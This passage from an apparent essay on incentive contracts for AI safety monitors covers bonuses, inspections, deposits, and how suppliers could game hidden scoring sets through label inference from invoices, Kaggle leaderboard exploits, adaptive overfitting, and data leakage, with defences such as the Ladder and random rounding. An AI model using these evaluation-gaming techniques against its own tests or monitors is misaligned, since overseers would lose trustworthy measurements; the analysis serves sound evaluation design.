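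A small bonus won't cover the cost of running a monitor, so the buyer has to combine it with a fixed monthly retainer. A $10,000 retainer and a $13,000 bonus for reaching 311 catches would bring the supplier of the better monitor about $21,500 a month on average, slightly more than its costs. Paying $500 for every catch would cost the buyer $160,000. The buyer can avoid most of that by paying only for catches above 280, which gives the supplier of the better monitor an average of $20,000 and the supplier of the cheaper one about $10,000. Paying a few dollars more per catch would then make the upgrade profitable.

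Linear pay has another advantage if the supplier can see its results during the month. Suppose the referee tests 200 harmful cases in the first half of the month and the monitor catches only 140. To reach 312, it would need to catch 172 of the next 200, and even the better monitor would do that only about 2% of the time. The supplier might as well run the cheaper monitor until the end of the month. At a fixed price per catch, the supplier earns the same extra amount from running the better monitor, whatever happened earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) cite their earlier proof that linear pay is optimal in a model where a worker can keep adjusting its effort as results come in.

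### When the buyer can cancel

The supplier also has to consider when the buyer might end the contract. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that some familiar payment rules fail if a customer can leave at any time. If the customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one, the supplier gets a single payment whichever model it uses, so a cheap model may be more profitable. If the customer pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the supplier earns nothing and has no reason to use a good model. A buyer would create this second problem by offering a bonus for a perfect record and cancelling after the first serious miss.

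In their solution, the buyer keeps a running measure of the evidence and pays according to its value when the contract ends. For the two monitors, the measure starts at 1. The buyer multiplies it by 0.9375 (0.75/0.80) for each catch and by 1.25 (0.25/0.20) for each miss. After 320 catches and 80 misses it is about 0.06, which is evidence for the better monitor. After 300 catches and 100 misses it is about 19, which is evidence for the cheaper one. The contract that needs the smallest budget pays a fixed sum if the measure is 1 or less at the end.

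With bad luck, the supplier of the better monitor could easily have a measure above 1 on the day the buyer cancels. The buyer can protect it by paying whenever the measure is 20 or less. For a monitor that really catches 80% of harmful cases, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25), so the supplier has at most a one in 20 chance of losing its payment, no matter when the buyer cancels. The higher limit also helps the supplier of the cheaper monitor, so on a single test of 400 harmful cases, the bonus needed to make the upgrade worthwhile rises from $13,000 to about $21,000.

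A buyer can use this method without knowing the cheaper monitor's catch rate. The buyer needs only the catch rate the supplier promised, and can choose any pair of multipliers that average 1 at that rate. A poor choice makes the contract more expensive, but Velasevic and colleagues used data on Claude models doing programming tasks and found that choices near the best one added little to the cost.

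### Work that the test does not measure

Some of a supplier's useful work won't affect its score. It can look for attacks that the scoring set doesn't contain, warn the buyer about weaknesses in its own monitor and explain its flags clearly enough for reviewers to act on them. Paying more for catches may draw staff away from this work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a builder who renovates a house to explain the problem. The client can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, and will divide it between speed and care as the client prefers. A bonus for speed makes the builder put all their effort into speed. If a house built without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even when the client can measure speed perfectly.

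They apply the same reasoning to teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results, who may neglect creative thinking to teach what the test covers. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

For a single task that the employer can measure, their formula for the best rate of pay is

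rate = B / (1 + r × C × σ²),

where B is the value of an extra unit of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement. Noisy scores call for weaker incentives because the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. When there is a second task that the employer can't measure, the best rate falls further if the two tasks compete for the worker's time. It rises if they support each other. Correcting bad labels in the training data, for instance, could help a monitor on both the scoring set and new attacks.

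The case for a pure fixed fee is weaker for monitors than for builders. A fixed fee relies on the supplier to do good work without a bonus, and a supplier that can save $10,000 a month by switching to a cheaper monitor may not do good work. A buyer would be safer giving the measurable tasks to one party and the rest to another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. One firm could run the monitor and earn a bonus for catches, while the buyer's staff or a second firm received fixed pay to look for new attacks.

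Research on electronics companies found that they tended to employ their own sales staff where each person's sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents elsewhere. By analogy, a buyer that can't measure most of what it wants from a monitoring supplier may be better off building the monitor itself.

### Paying for a closer look

The buyer can reduce the uncertainty by paying for a second, more careful inspection, such as an expert review of the supplier's system. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies contracts that say in advance when the buyer will inspect and how the result will affect the payment. But the cost of inspection can cancel the gain. The upgrade in the running example creates $15,000 of value, so if verifying it required a $15,000 inspection every month, the buyer might as well accept the cheaper monitor.

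Inspecting at random is cheaper than inspecting every month. Suppose an $8,000 inspection reveals for certain which monitor the supplier is using. The buyer could inspect every month and pay a $10,000 bonus if it finds the better one. It could also inspect one month in ten and pay $100,000, or one month in a hundred and pay $1 million. The average bonus is $10,000 a month in all three cases, but the average inspection cost falls from $8,000 to $800 to $80. Garbuz and colleagues show that the buyer can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger bonus. But no real supplier would want to wait years for a million-dollar bonus, and few buyers could be trusted to pay it.

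They suggest a rule that an inspection may only reduce the payment. This limits how rarely the buyer can inspect, because the supplier can't lose more than the payment it was due. If the supplier earns $20,000 a month and saves $10,000 by using the cheaper monitor, the buyer has to inspect at least every other month on average, which costs $4,000 a month. In one of their small numerical examples, random inspection under this rule cut the buyer's total cost by only about 3%.

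A buyer can apply the same idea to testing. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) suggest running a small set of tests first and a larger set only if the first results justify it. In their experiments on answering questions and writing code, these contracts did better than contracts with a fixed testing plan. The referee in the running example could begin with 100 harmful cases and use the other 300 only when the result was close to the threshold. That would save money and expose fewer hidden cases to the supplier.

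### Deposits, delayed pay and clawback

For a penalty to deter slacking, the supplier must have enough to lose:

amount at risk ≥ money saved by slacking / chance of detection.

If the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of detecting the cheaper monitor, the supplier needs to have $100,000 at risk to be deterred from saving $10,000. Losing its monthly pay of $20,000 wouldn't be nearly enough. Contract theory usually assumes limited liability, meaning the buyer can't make the supplier pay the buyer. *Adaptive Contracts* calls this assumption fundamental, and the linear contracts of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also rule out negative payments.

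A deposit, or stake, gets around the limit. If the supplier puts up $80,000 and also stands to lose a month's pay, it has $100,000 at risk, and the buyer can inspect one month in ten instead of every other month. Inspection costs fall from $4,000 a month to $800. Tying up $80,000 costs the supplier about $670 a month at 10% annual interest, so the two companies together still save money.

A large deposit is much less effective when the evidence is noisy. If the supplier lost $100,000 whenever it scored below 311, bad luck alone would cost an honest supplier about $12,000 a month on average, and it would take part only if the buyer raised its fee by that much. The buyer should therefore reserve large penalties for clear evidence, such as proof that the supplier switched models, and let only small sums depend on monthly scores.

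Delaying payment gives the buyer time to discover failures that the monthly test doesn't reveal. One of the incidents described earlier happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, so a delay of a month or two might achieve little. If the buyer held back the whole $20,000 for eight months, the supplier would need $160,000 of its own money to keep the monitor running until the first payment arrived. Interest at 10% would add about $1,300 to the cost of each month's service. If the buyer held back only part of the fee, the supplier would need less of its own money but would also have less to lose if the monitor failed.

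With clawback, the buyer pays on time and demands the money back if it later discovers a failure. In principle, this can be equivalent to a bonus. For example, a $10,000 retainer with a $13,000 bonus pays the same as a $23,000 fee from which the supplier must return $13,000 if it fails the test. Velasevic and colleagues note that their single payment at the end of a contract could become monthly payments with refunds. But by the time the buyer demands a refund, the supplier may have spent the money, paid it out to its owners or gone out of business. Holding the money in a third party's account would protect the buyer, but it would tie up the supplier's money again.

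All these arrangements favour wealthy suppliers. A small firm with an excellent monitor may be unable to put up a deposit or wait eight months for its fee, so the buyer could end up choosing among large firms with worse monitors.

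## How scores and invoices reveal the test answers

Suppose the buyer in the running example pays $250 per catch and uses the same scoring set every month. In June the supplier's monitor catches 320 harmful cases and the supplier receives $80,000. In July the supplier changes only one answer, flagging a transcript the monitor ignored in June. The transcript is harmful if the July payment rises to $80,250 and harmless if it stays at $80,000. The supplier has learned one label without breaking into anything, and it can use that label as long as the buyer keeps the set.

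A buyer that pays for probabilities reveals labels much faster. If the monitor reports 50% for a case, its Brier loss is 0.25 whichever label is right. If it reports r instead, the two labels produce losses that differ by 1 − 2r. At $250 per unit of loss, the label changes the payment by $250 if the monitor reports 0, by $125 if it reports 25%, and by $62.50 if it reports 37.5%. The supplier can pick 15 cases that it reported at 50% last month and choose new reports so that this difference starts at $250 and halves with each case. The 15 labels have 32,768 possible combinations, and the resulting payments are all at least a cent and a half apart, so an invoice accurate to the cent reveals all 15 labels.

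### The access a supplier needs

To do this, the supplier must recognise a particular case, control the monitor's answer to it, see the same case again, keep every other answer the same and receive an exact figure. A supplier that hosts its own monitor and stores the transcripts, as Apollo Research does in the hosted version of Watcher, could easily do the first two. A monitor built on a language model may answer the same question differently from month to month, but a supplier that stores transcripts can also store the answers and reuse them.

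A buyer can block the method at several points. The referee can run a sealed copy of the monitor on its own computers and return only a score, so the supplier never sees the cases. The buyer can also use new cases every month, so that old labels are of little use.

Even with a sealed copy, the supplier can find out whether the scoring set contains a certain kind of transcript. For example, it could make the July version flag everything that mentions a certain chemical. If the payment then rises by $1,500, the supplier learns that the scoring set contains six harmful transcripts about that chemical that the June version missed.

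### A perfect score without a model

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes this kind of attack in a real contest. Intel and MobileODT asked Kaggle contestants to sort cervical scans into three categories so that software could recommend a treatment. In the first stage, a contestant could submit probabilities for 512 test images up to five times a day, and Kaggle returned the exact average log loss over all 512.

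Whitehill divided the images in each submission into three groups:

- For images whose labels he had already worked out, he gave the right answer with near certainty, so their loss was almost zero.
- For most of the others, he gave each category a probability of one third, so their loss was ln 3 whatever the label.
- For the few images he was testing, usually six, he gave uneven probabilities that he had chosen in advance.

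Whitehill subtracted the known losses to get the loss on the six images. Six images, each in one of three categories, have 729 possible sets of labels, and he had picked the probabilities so that each set produced a recognisably different loss. With fewer than 100 submissions, he had all 512 labels and a loss of 0.00000. He tied with several other contestants and ranked fourth of 848, without training a model or downloading the data.

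Kaggle awarded the $100,000 prize based on a larger test set, and the 512 images made up only a quarter of it. Whitehill used uniform guesses for the rest and fell to 225th. He still finished ahead of more than 600 contestants, which suggests that even a partial answer key can greatly improve a contestant's rank.

Limiting how close reported probabilities can get to 0 or 1, which the log rule requires anyway, does little to stop the attack. Kaggle's limit was about 10⁻¹⁵. Raising it to 0.1% would cut the range of possible losses on a yes-or-no case from about 34.5 to 6.9. But each additional label only doubles the number of combinations the attacker has to tell apart, so with a range one fifth as wide, the attacker would recover only two or three fewer labels per submission.

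*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) proves that a single log-loss score, calculated with unlimited precision, can reveal every label in a test set. The proof relies on every whole number having only one factorisation into primes. Suppose a monitor gives three transcripts probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6 of being harmful, which are odds of 2, 3 and 5 to 1. If only the first and third are harmful, the probabilities it gave to the true labels multiply to 2/3 × 1/4 × 5/6 = 10/72. The supplier can recover this product from the log loss and multiply it by 72, the product of the denominators, to get 10. Since 10 is 2 × 5, only the first and third transcripts can be harmful. Real scores have limited precision, which is why Whitehill had to work in batches.

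The area under the curve reveals less. In *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015), a contestant scores 0.985 on a test with 45 negative and 55 positive cases. Knowing those two counts, the contestant can be certain that its seven lowest-ranked cases are negative and its 17 highest-ranked are positive, because any other arrangement would give a lower score. The same formula is almost useless to a supplier on the running example's scoring set. An area of 0.998 would prove that the 20,000 or so least suspicious transcripts are harmless, which the supplier would have guessed, but would not prove any transcript harmful. Whitehill also shows that the number of answer keys consistent with a given score grows exponentially with the size of the test, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

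### Learning from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simpler attack that needs only accuracy scores:

1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Note the score of each set.
3. Discard the sets that scored worse than half.
4. For each case, give the majority answer of the remaining sets.

Each surviving set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After k scores on n cases, the measured accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The final answers are still no better than coin flips on new cases.

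*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives code for a slightly stronger version that reverses the unlucky sets instead of discarding them. On 400 cases, half of them harmful, this version should reach about 55% accuracy after 12 scores, 66% after 100 and 78% after 365.

The attack also works on a sealed test, because the supplier can replace random answers with random rules. Suppose 40 of the 400 harmful cases in the running example score so close to the threshold that a tiny nudge decides whether the monitor flags them. Each month the supplier adds a rule that nudges scores up or down according to a number computed from the transcript's text. The number is unrelated to harm, so about 20 of the 40 land above the threshold, give or take three. After 12 invoices, the supplier combines the rules, reversing those that did badly. The combined rule should lift about 27 of the 40 above the threshold,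 which earns another $1,750 a month but catches nothing extra in real traffic. With 100 scores it would lift about 36, or 16 extra catches, close to the 20 that the supplier would gain by paying $10,000 a month for the better monitor.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a defence called the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. In terms of a monitor's miss rate, it works as follows:

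1. The referee chooses a step, such as five percentage points, and starts with no published rate.
2. When a new version arrives, the referee measures its miss rate on the scoring set.
3. If this rate is more than one step below the published rate, the referee rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it.
4. Otherwise, the referee publishes the old rate again.

If the published rate is 25% and a new version misses 22%, the supplier still sees 25%. If the new version misses 19%, the supplier sees 20%. With a step of five points, the published rate can change only about 20 times, however many versions the supplier submits. Random changes quickly stop producing information, because each lucky improvement makes the next one harder.

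A second version replaces the fixed step with a required improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the cases on which the old and new monitors disagree. If the new monitor catches 30 harmful cases that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught, it is ahead by 20. One standard error is a little over six cases, so the referee publishes the new score.

Blum and Hardt tested this version on 4,000 simulated labels. The random-guess attack greatly inflated scores under Kaggle's usual system, but under the Ladder the bias stayed within the range expected by chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's.

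The Ladder's serious flaw as a payment rule is that it tracks the best version so far. A supplier could submit an excellent monitor in January, switch to a cheap one in February and keep collecting January's rate. The buyer could let the published rate fall as well as rise, but the supplier could then move it up and down indefinitely and learn something about the test answers each time. The proof that the Ladder is safe would no longer apply, because it depends on the rate changing only a limited number of times.

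### What the guarantee is worth with 400 cases

For a step of η and an extra margin of ε, Blum and Hardt prove that after t submissions

chance of an error above ε + η ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1).

The error is the gap between the published rate and the true rate of the best version so far. With 400 harmful cases and 12 submissions, even the best choice of step guarantees only that the error is below about 41 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The buyer would need more than 220,000 harmful cases to guarantee an error below five points. Collecting that many would take over 200 years at 80 confirmed catches a month.

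The formula covers the worst possible attack, and the Ladder did far better in the experiments. But no method could do extremely well with so few cases. Even if the supplier chose 12 monitors in advance and learned nothing between tests, the standard formula guarantees only that all 12 scores are within about nine points of the truth. Blum and Hardt prove that any method's error must be at least a constant times √(ln k / n), which is about eight points for k = 12 monitors and n = 400 cases if the constant is 1.

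Hardt later narrowed the gap between the guarantee and this limit with the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to each comparison and to each score it publishes. With n test cases, the Ladder's error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) and the Shaky Ladder's as n^(−0.4). For 400 cases these expressions equal 0.14 and 0.09, but they leave out constants and logarithms that make both errors larger.

### Attacks on the Ladder

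The Ladder still publishes an accurate score whenever a version improves enough, and an attacker can exploit those scores. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* with a simulated contest of 120 data points, about a third of them in the public test. Each data point had 1,000 measurements, none of which had any real connection to the quantity to predict.

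The attacker submits a separate model for each of 1,000 measurements and keeps the measurement behind the last jump in the published score. The attacker then tries adding each of the other 999 and again keeps the one behind the last jump. After ten rounds, the error on the public test had fallen to about 0.4, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. On new data the error would still have been about 1. The attack takes almost 10,000 submissions, so it threatens a buyer that lets suppliers test new versions automatically, but hardly one that sends a monthly invoice.

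Their remedy, LadderBoot, hides the exact score. The referee draws several samples from the test results, allowing repeats, calculates the score on each and publishes the average. Averaging ten samples left enough noise to hide most of the jumps, while averaging 1,000 left too little. An attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the answers, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend limiting submissions or rejecting those that are identical or very similar.

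Hardt found another way to attack the original Ladder. An attacker that guesses randomly soon stops learning anything because its guesses no longer beat the published score. But an attacker that already knows the answers to some easy cases can deliberately get them wrong at first, then correct a few at a time. Each batch of corrections improves the score enough for the Ladder to publish a new one, which also carries information about the hard cases.

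In Hardt's simulations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the random-guess attack. With 400 cases, that standard deviation is 15 percentage points, or $15,000 a month at $250 per catch. The true difference between the supplier's two monitors is worth $5,000 a month, and averaging over a year would still leave noise of about $4,300 a month.

### How often ordinary contestants overfit

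Adaptive overfitting means fitting a model to a particular test by using the scores of earlier attempts. It can happen without intent to cheat, since developers keep the changes that improve their score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle's contests as clear evidence that it happens often.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), using 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and Kaggle decides the winner on the private part. If people were overfitting to the public part, their scores on it would be noticeably higher than on the private part. In most contests the two scores matched closely, and even among the best entries any overfitting typically raised public accuracy by less than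 one percentage point.

The exceptions usually had very small tests or different kinds of public and private cases. One had 400 public cases and 100 private ones, and another had 209 of each. These contests are weak evidence that the running example, which also has 400 harmful cases, is at risk, because scores on 100 or 200 cases can differ by several points by chance.

More recent experiments also find small effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that fitting the validation data too closely did no harm in about 60% of them. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set raised scores on every benchmark, but the gain was usually smaller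 than the variation from other sources of chance. Rankings barely changed when every competitor did this, but the comparison was unfair when only one did. The paper cites a 2026 study in which a single model tuned this way reached the top ranks of a set of public leaderboards.

A paid supplier has a stronger reason to overfit than a Kaggle contestant. Private cases decide the contestant's final rank, so fitting the public ones too closely wastes effort and may lower that rank. The supplier in the running example earns money on the same cases that produced its earlier scores, so it would not suffer a drop like Whitehill's from fourth to 225th.

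The type of task may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is harder when each test question has many possible answers, but a safety monitor usually has only two. However, a monthly invoice gives the supplier 12 scores a year, while some of the Kaggle contests received tens of thousands of submissions.

An honest supplier would gain too. Suppose it tries 12 versions that all have a true catch rate of 80% and keeps the one with the best score. Versions of the same product make mostly the same errors. If their results had a correlation of 0.9, that version would score about one point above its true rate on average, worth an extra $1,000 a month for as long as the buyer kept the test set. If the errors were independent, it would score about 83.3% on average, worth an extra $3,300 a month.

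### Coarse, noisy and infrequent payments

The simplest protection is to give suppliers a practice set, let them test on it as often as they like and never base payment on it. Whitehill likewise recommends judging contestants only on cases that their earlier scores did not cover. Each payment still reveals something about the test set used to calculate it, unless the buyer replaces that set.

Rounding the scores makes labels harder to recover. Whitehill varied the number of decimal places in the reported loss in a simulated three-category test, where the referee scored only a hidden quarter of 2,048 cases.

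| Decimal places | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 38.8% |
| Guessing without a score | 33.3% |

Rounding payments to the nearest $5,000, the equivalent of 20 catches, would hide a single changed answer in most months. But one more catch could then raise the payment by $5,000. A supplier with 309 catches would receive $75,000, and one with 310 would receive $80,000. A supplier that knew it was at such a boundary could test one transcript at a time, as before. A contract with a single threshold has the same weakness. The supplier learns only whether it passed, but a few answers can decide the whole bonus.

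The buyer can avoid these edges by rounding at random. For 313 catches, the referee would pay for 320 catches 65% of the time and for 300 the other 35%. The average is still 313, so each additional catch still adds $250 to the supplier's expected pay. Random rounding would also weaken the attack on the 40 borderline cases, so that after 12 invoices the supplier would gain two or three catches instead of seven. The payment would vary by up to $2,500 either way in a typical month, which a small supplier might accept more readily than Hardt's $15,000.

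The supplier could submit the same monitor every month and average the payments to remove the noise. The buyer can't reject these repeats as a contest could, because it has to keep paying for a monitor that hasn't changed. The referee should therefore reuse the original random result until the supplier makes a real change. Noise also gives only partial protection. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) describes attacks that recover some labels from noisy scores, each taking no more than about ten seconds of computing.

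Random payments are also harder to audit. A supplier that receives $75,000 for 313 catches can't tell whether the referee made a fair draw or underpaid. Someone other than the buyer should make the draw and keep a record that an auditor can check after the buyer has retired the cases.

### When one supplier's pay reveals another's answers

If the buyer splits the $250 for each case equally among the suppliers that flagged it, a supplier's invoice also shows whether competitors flagged the same cases. Suppose supplier B flags one more transcript than last month and nothing else changes. If its pay rises by $250, the transcript is harmful and supplier A missed it, while a rise of $125 means A flagged it too. B could use this to copy A's answers even though the referee had sealed both submissions.

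*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) studies how to keep each participant's forecast secret in a market that pays for accurate forecasts. It uses differential privacy, a standard under which changing one participant's report can change the probability of anything the others observe by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

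Cummings and colleagues begin with a simple betting pool in which each participant states a probability and puts up some money. In an ordinary pool, the operator compares each participant's score with the average and moves money from the less accurate to the more accurate. Gains and losses add up to zero, so if everyone but one participant shares their results, they can work out exactly what that participant won or lost. The modified pool instead compares each score with a noisy average, and it breaks even only on average. With ε = 1, one participant's report can change the chance of any particular payment to the others by a factor of at most about 2.7, but expected gains and losses shrink to 63% of their usual size.

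A continuous market, where each participant sees the current forecast and may change it, is much harder to keep private. The operator can add noise to the published forecast to hide individual trades, but traders can bet against the noise. For example, a trader who believes the right probability is 60% can expect to profit by moving the forecast back towards 60% whenever noise pushes it to 55% or 65%. The trader can repeat this for as long as the noise continues, so the operator's losses have no limit unless the noise fades away, which makes later trades visible.

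Cummings and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of markets with added noise, an operator that limits its losses must let e^ε grow faster than linearly with the number of trades, so the privacy guarantee becomes very weak after many trades.

*Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) avoids the result by charging a fee for each trade. Traders pay the fee before seeing the next piece of noise, and it covers what they can expect to gain by betting against that noise. The fee keeps out traders who disagree only slightly with the forecast, but those who disagree strongly can still profit.

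The fee alone doesn't limit the operator's loss, because a private market must be larger when it has more traders, and the possible loss grows with its size. Frongillo and Waggoner therefore run the market in stages, each designed for four times as many traders as the one before. The fees from a full stage more than cover the possible loss in the next, and the market ends at the first stage that doesn't fill up. This keeps the total loss below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of traders.

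That limit can be high. In a market on one yes-or-no question, with contracts that pay $1, a fee of five cents and ε = 1, the operator might use Hanson's logarithmic rule and want 95% confidence that noise never moves the forecast by more than five points. The formula then caps the loss at about $90,000. That is nearly the buyer's whole monthly fund for one transcript. The design is for markets with thousands of traders, but an AI developer will have only a few monitor suppliers.

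Cummings and colleagues mention a much simpler way to keep reports private, paying each participant according to its own score alone. They set it aside because the operator's gains and losses would no longer balance, but a buyer with a performance fund doesn't need them to. The buyer would pay more than once for cases that several suppliers catch, but each supplier's invoices would disclose nothing about its competitors. Each supplier could still work out the labels from its own invoices, just as every participant in the private markets learns the true outcome when the market pays out.

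## How test data leaked in Kaggle competitions

Whitehill needed Kaggle's scores to work out the answers in the Intel and MobileODT contest. Other contestants have found answers without the scores, because the answers were available elsewhere or could be worked out from the test files. A monitor supplier could find the answers to a scoring set in the same ways, and rounding its invoices or adding noise to them would not prevent this.

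*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as letting a model use information about its target that it could not legitimately have. The target is whatever the model has to predict, which for a monitor is whether a transcript is harmful. The paper's main remedy is a strict separation between learning and predicting, so that the model learns to rely only on clues it will also have when it makes a real prediction.

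A clue can therefore be fair for one monitor and leakage for another. Suppose a coding agent deletes a database and then apologises. A monitor that reviews transcripts the next day can fairly use the apology as evidence, but one that has to stop the deletion can't, because the agent has not yet apologised. If the referee tests the second monitor on complete transcripts, that monitor will score better than it does in real use.

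Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly, according to DataEval's *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for a tool that checks datasets. Their definition also includes test cases that differ from the cases the result is supposed to be about. By that standard, a scoring set of artificial attacks can mislead a buyer even if no supplier has seen it.

### Answers available elsewhere

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly people would adopt a pet from its online listing. It wanted to use the winning entries to help shelters write better listings. A team of three called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize.

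According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained the answers for the test pets, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. It hid the encoded answers in its program, which looked up the answer for one pet in ten and used an ordinary model for the rest. The lookup ran through many layers of functions with dull names such as "process" and "get_dict". PetFinder.my's founder said the team had used only some of the answers so that its score would look realistic.

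Nobody noticed the lookup for nine months. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth in the contest, found it in the code after volunteering to help build the winning entries into the website. He calculated that without it the team would have scored about 0.43 and come around 100th.

Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. Correct answers for one pet in ten should remove roughly a tenth of the error, raising a score of 0.43 only to about 0.48. Either the program used far more answers than Vice reports or the two scores are not comparable. Minixhofer's estimate of the team's rank is probably the better guide to how much the answers helped, since he had worked with the code.

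Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its top-ranked contestants, because the evidence pointed to him as the main culprit. Pleskov also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. He apologised, said he had wanted ranking points, and said he intended to return the prize money. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code, because its rules required an open-source licence but not publication.

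Publishing the code would do less to protect the buyer of a monitor. A language model can memorise test cases during training, and this is harder to spot in its parameters than a lookup function is in code. Few suppliers would agree to publish their product anyway.

In the running example, a lookup covering one harmful case in ten would contain 40 answers. The supplier's cheaper monitor would already catch about 30 of those, so the other ten would bring in an extra $2,500 a month at $250 per catch. If the supplier chose 40 cases that its monitor usually misses, it would gain about $10,000 a month.

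Removing names from test data doesn't necessarily protect the answers. Kaufman and colleagues cite controversy over a 2011 contest to predict connections in a social network. Its winners, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein, described their method as "link prediction by deanonymization" in the title of a later paper. A contestant who identifies the anonymous people in a dataset can look up their connections instead of predicting them. A supplier could similarly search the web for a phrase from a test case and find the forum post where the attack first appeared.

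Monitor suppliers may also learn the answers by helping to make the test, which contestants usually can't do. A buyer may ask for their help because they know a lot about attacks, and few other people are qualified to write or label them. Suppose the supplier of the cheaper monitor labelled 100 of the 400 harmful cases. If it trained its monitor to catch all of those, the monitor would catch 325 cases on average, five more than the better monitor from an honest supplier.

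A supplier has an advantage on the cases it wrote, even if it never trains on them. People tend to write the kinds of attacks they have already thought about, and a supplier will have built its monitor to catch those kinds. The referee should therefore leave a supplier's cases out when calculating that supplier's pay. The buyer can still use them to test competing monitors, although the supplier then has a reason to write cases that its competitors' monitors will miss.

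### Clues in the files

A test case can also reveal its label through details unrelated to its content. *Data leakages*, a set of online notes, lists the size and creation date of image and sound files, identification numbers and row order as possible sources. Identification numbers may contain traces of the answer, particularly if they were generated from the data, and neighbouring rows may share a label. The notes advise organisers to erase or change the file details, leave out the identification numbers and shuffle the rows.

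Row order alone can reveal the test labels. If an organiser sorts a file by label before dividing it into training and test data, and keeps the order in both parts, all the harmless test cases come before the harmful ones. A contestant then only has to guess where the harmful cases begin, and can get a nearly perfect score without reading any of the cases.

Medical data can contain leaks of this kind. Perlich, Melville and colleagues write in *Breast Cancer Identification* that discovering predictive information in the patient data was one of the most important parts of their winning entry to the KDD Cup 2008, a contest held outside Kaggle. Even a patient number could be predictive. If a cancer hospital and a screening clinic number their patients differently, the number shows where a patient was treated, and patients at the cancer hospital are much more likely to have cancer. A model that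 relied on the numbers would do well on the test but be useless at a third hospital.

Organisers sometimes hide what their data means, but the data can still contain clues to how it was produced. *Beating The Best* (Muir, 2019), a contestant's slides for a talk, describes Santander's contest about the value of bank customers as an interesting problem with no explanation. According to the slides, a leak emerged and competitors revolted. The slides also say that the raw data gave vital clues about the process behind it, which 4,483 other entrants missed, and that the winner had code but no explanation. A buyer that receives an excellent score without an explanation can't tell whether the monitor has learned to recognise harm or something peculiar to the test.

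For monitors, the most likely clue to the right answer is the source of a case. Real harmful transcripts are scarce, so a buyer will usually generate many harmful cases with a language model and take the harmless ones from ordinary traffic. The artificial cases may share favourite phrases, unusually tidy formatting or invented company names. Suppose 300 of the 400 harmful cases come from one language model and have a recognisable style. A monitor that flagged only that style would have a catch rate of 75% and almost no false alarms. Its supplier would earn $75,000 a month, the same as for the cheaper monitor, even though the monitor might catch nothing in real traffic.

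Even if the supplier knows none of this, training its monitor on artificial attacks made in the same way may teach the monitor their style, because style is often easier to detect than intent.

The remedy is to generate harmless cases with the same language model and similar instructions. If the referee adds 300 of these to the 100,000 harmless cases, a monitor that flags the style will raise 300 false alarms, three times as many as the contract allows. The referee should also report the false alarm rate on these 300 cases separately. A monitor that flags 60 of them stays within the overall limit, but a 20% false alarm rate suggests that it relies partly on style.

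Editing can also leave marks that show which transcripts are harmful. Apollo Research tested Watcher by inserting harmful steps into records of real work. The surrounding steps are realistic, but an inserted step may refer to a file that doesn't exist or be written more formally than the rest. METR had a model delete any mention of the instructions to misbehave from an agent's reasoning, and any resulting gaps could also be clues. Making similar but harmless edits to some of the harmless transcripts would reduce the problem.

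### Near-copies and information from the future

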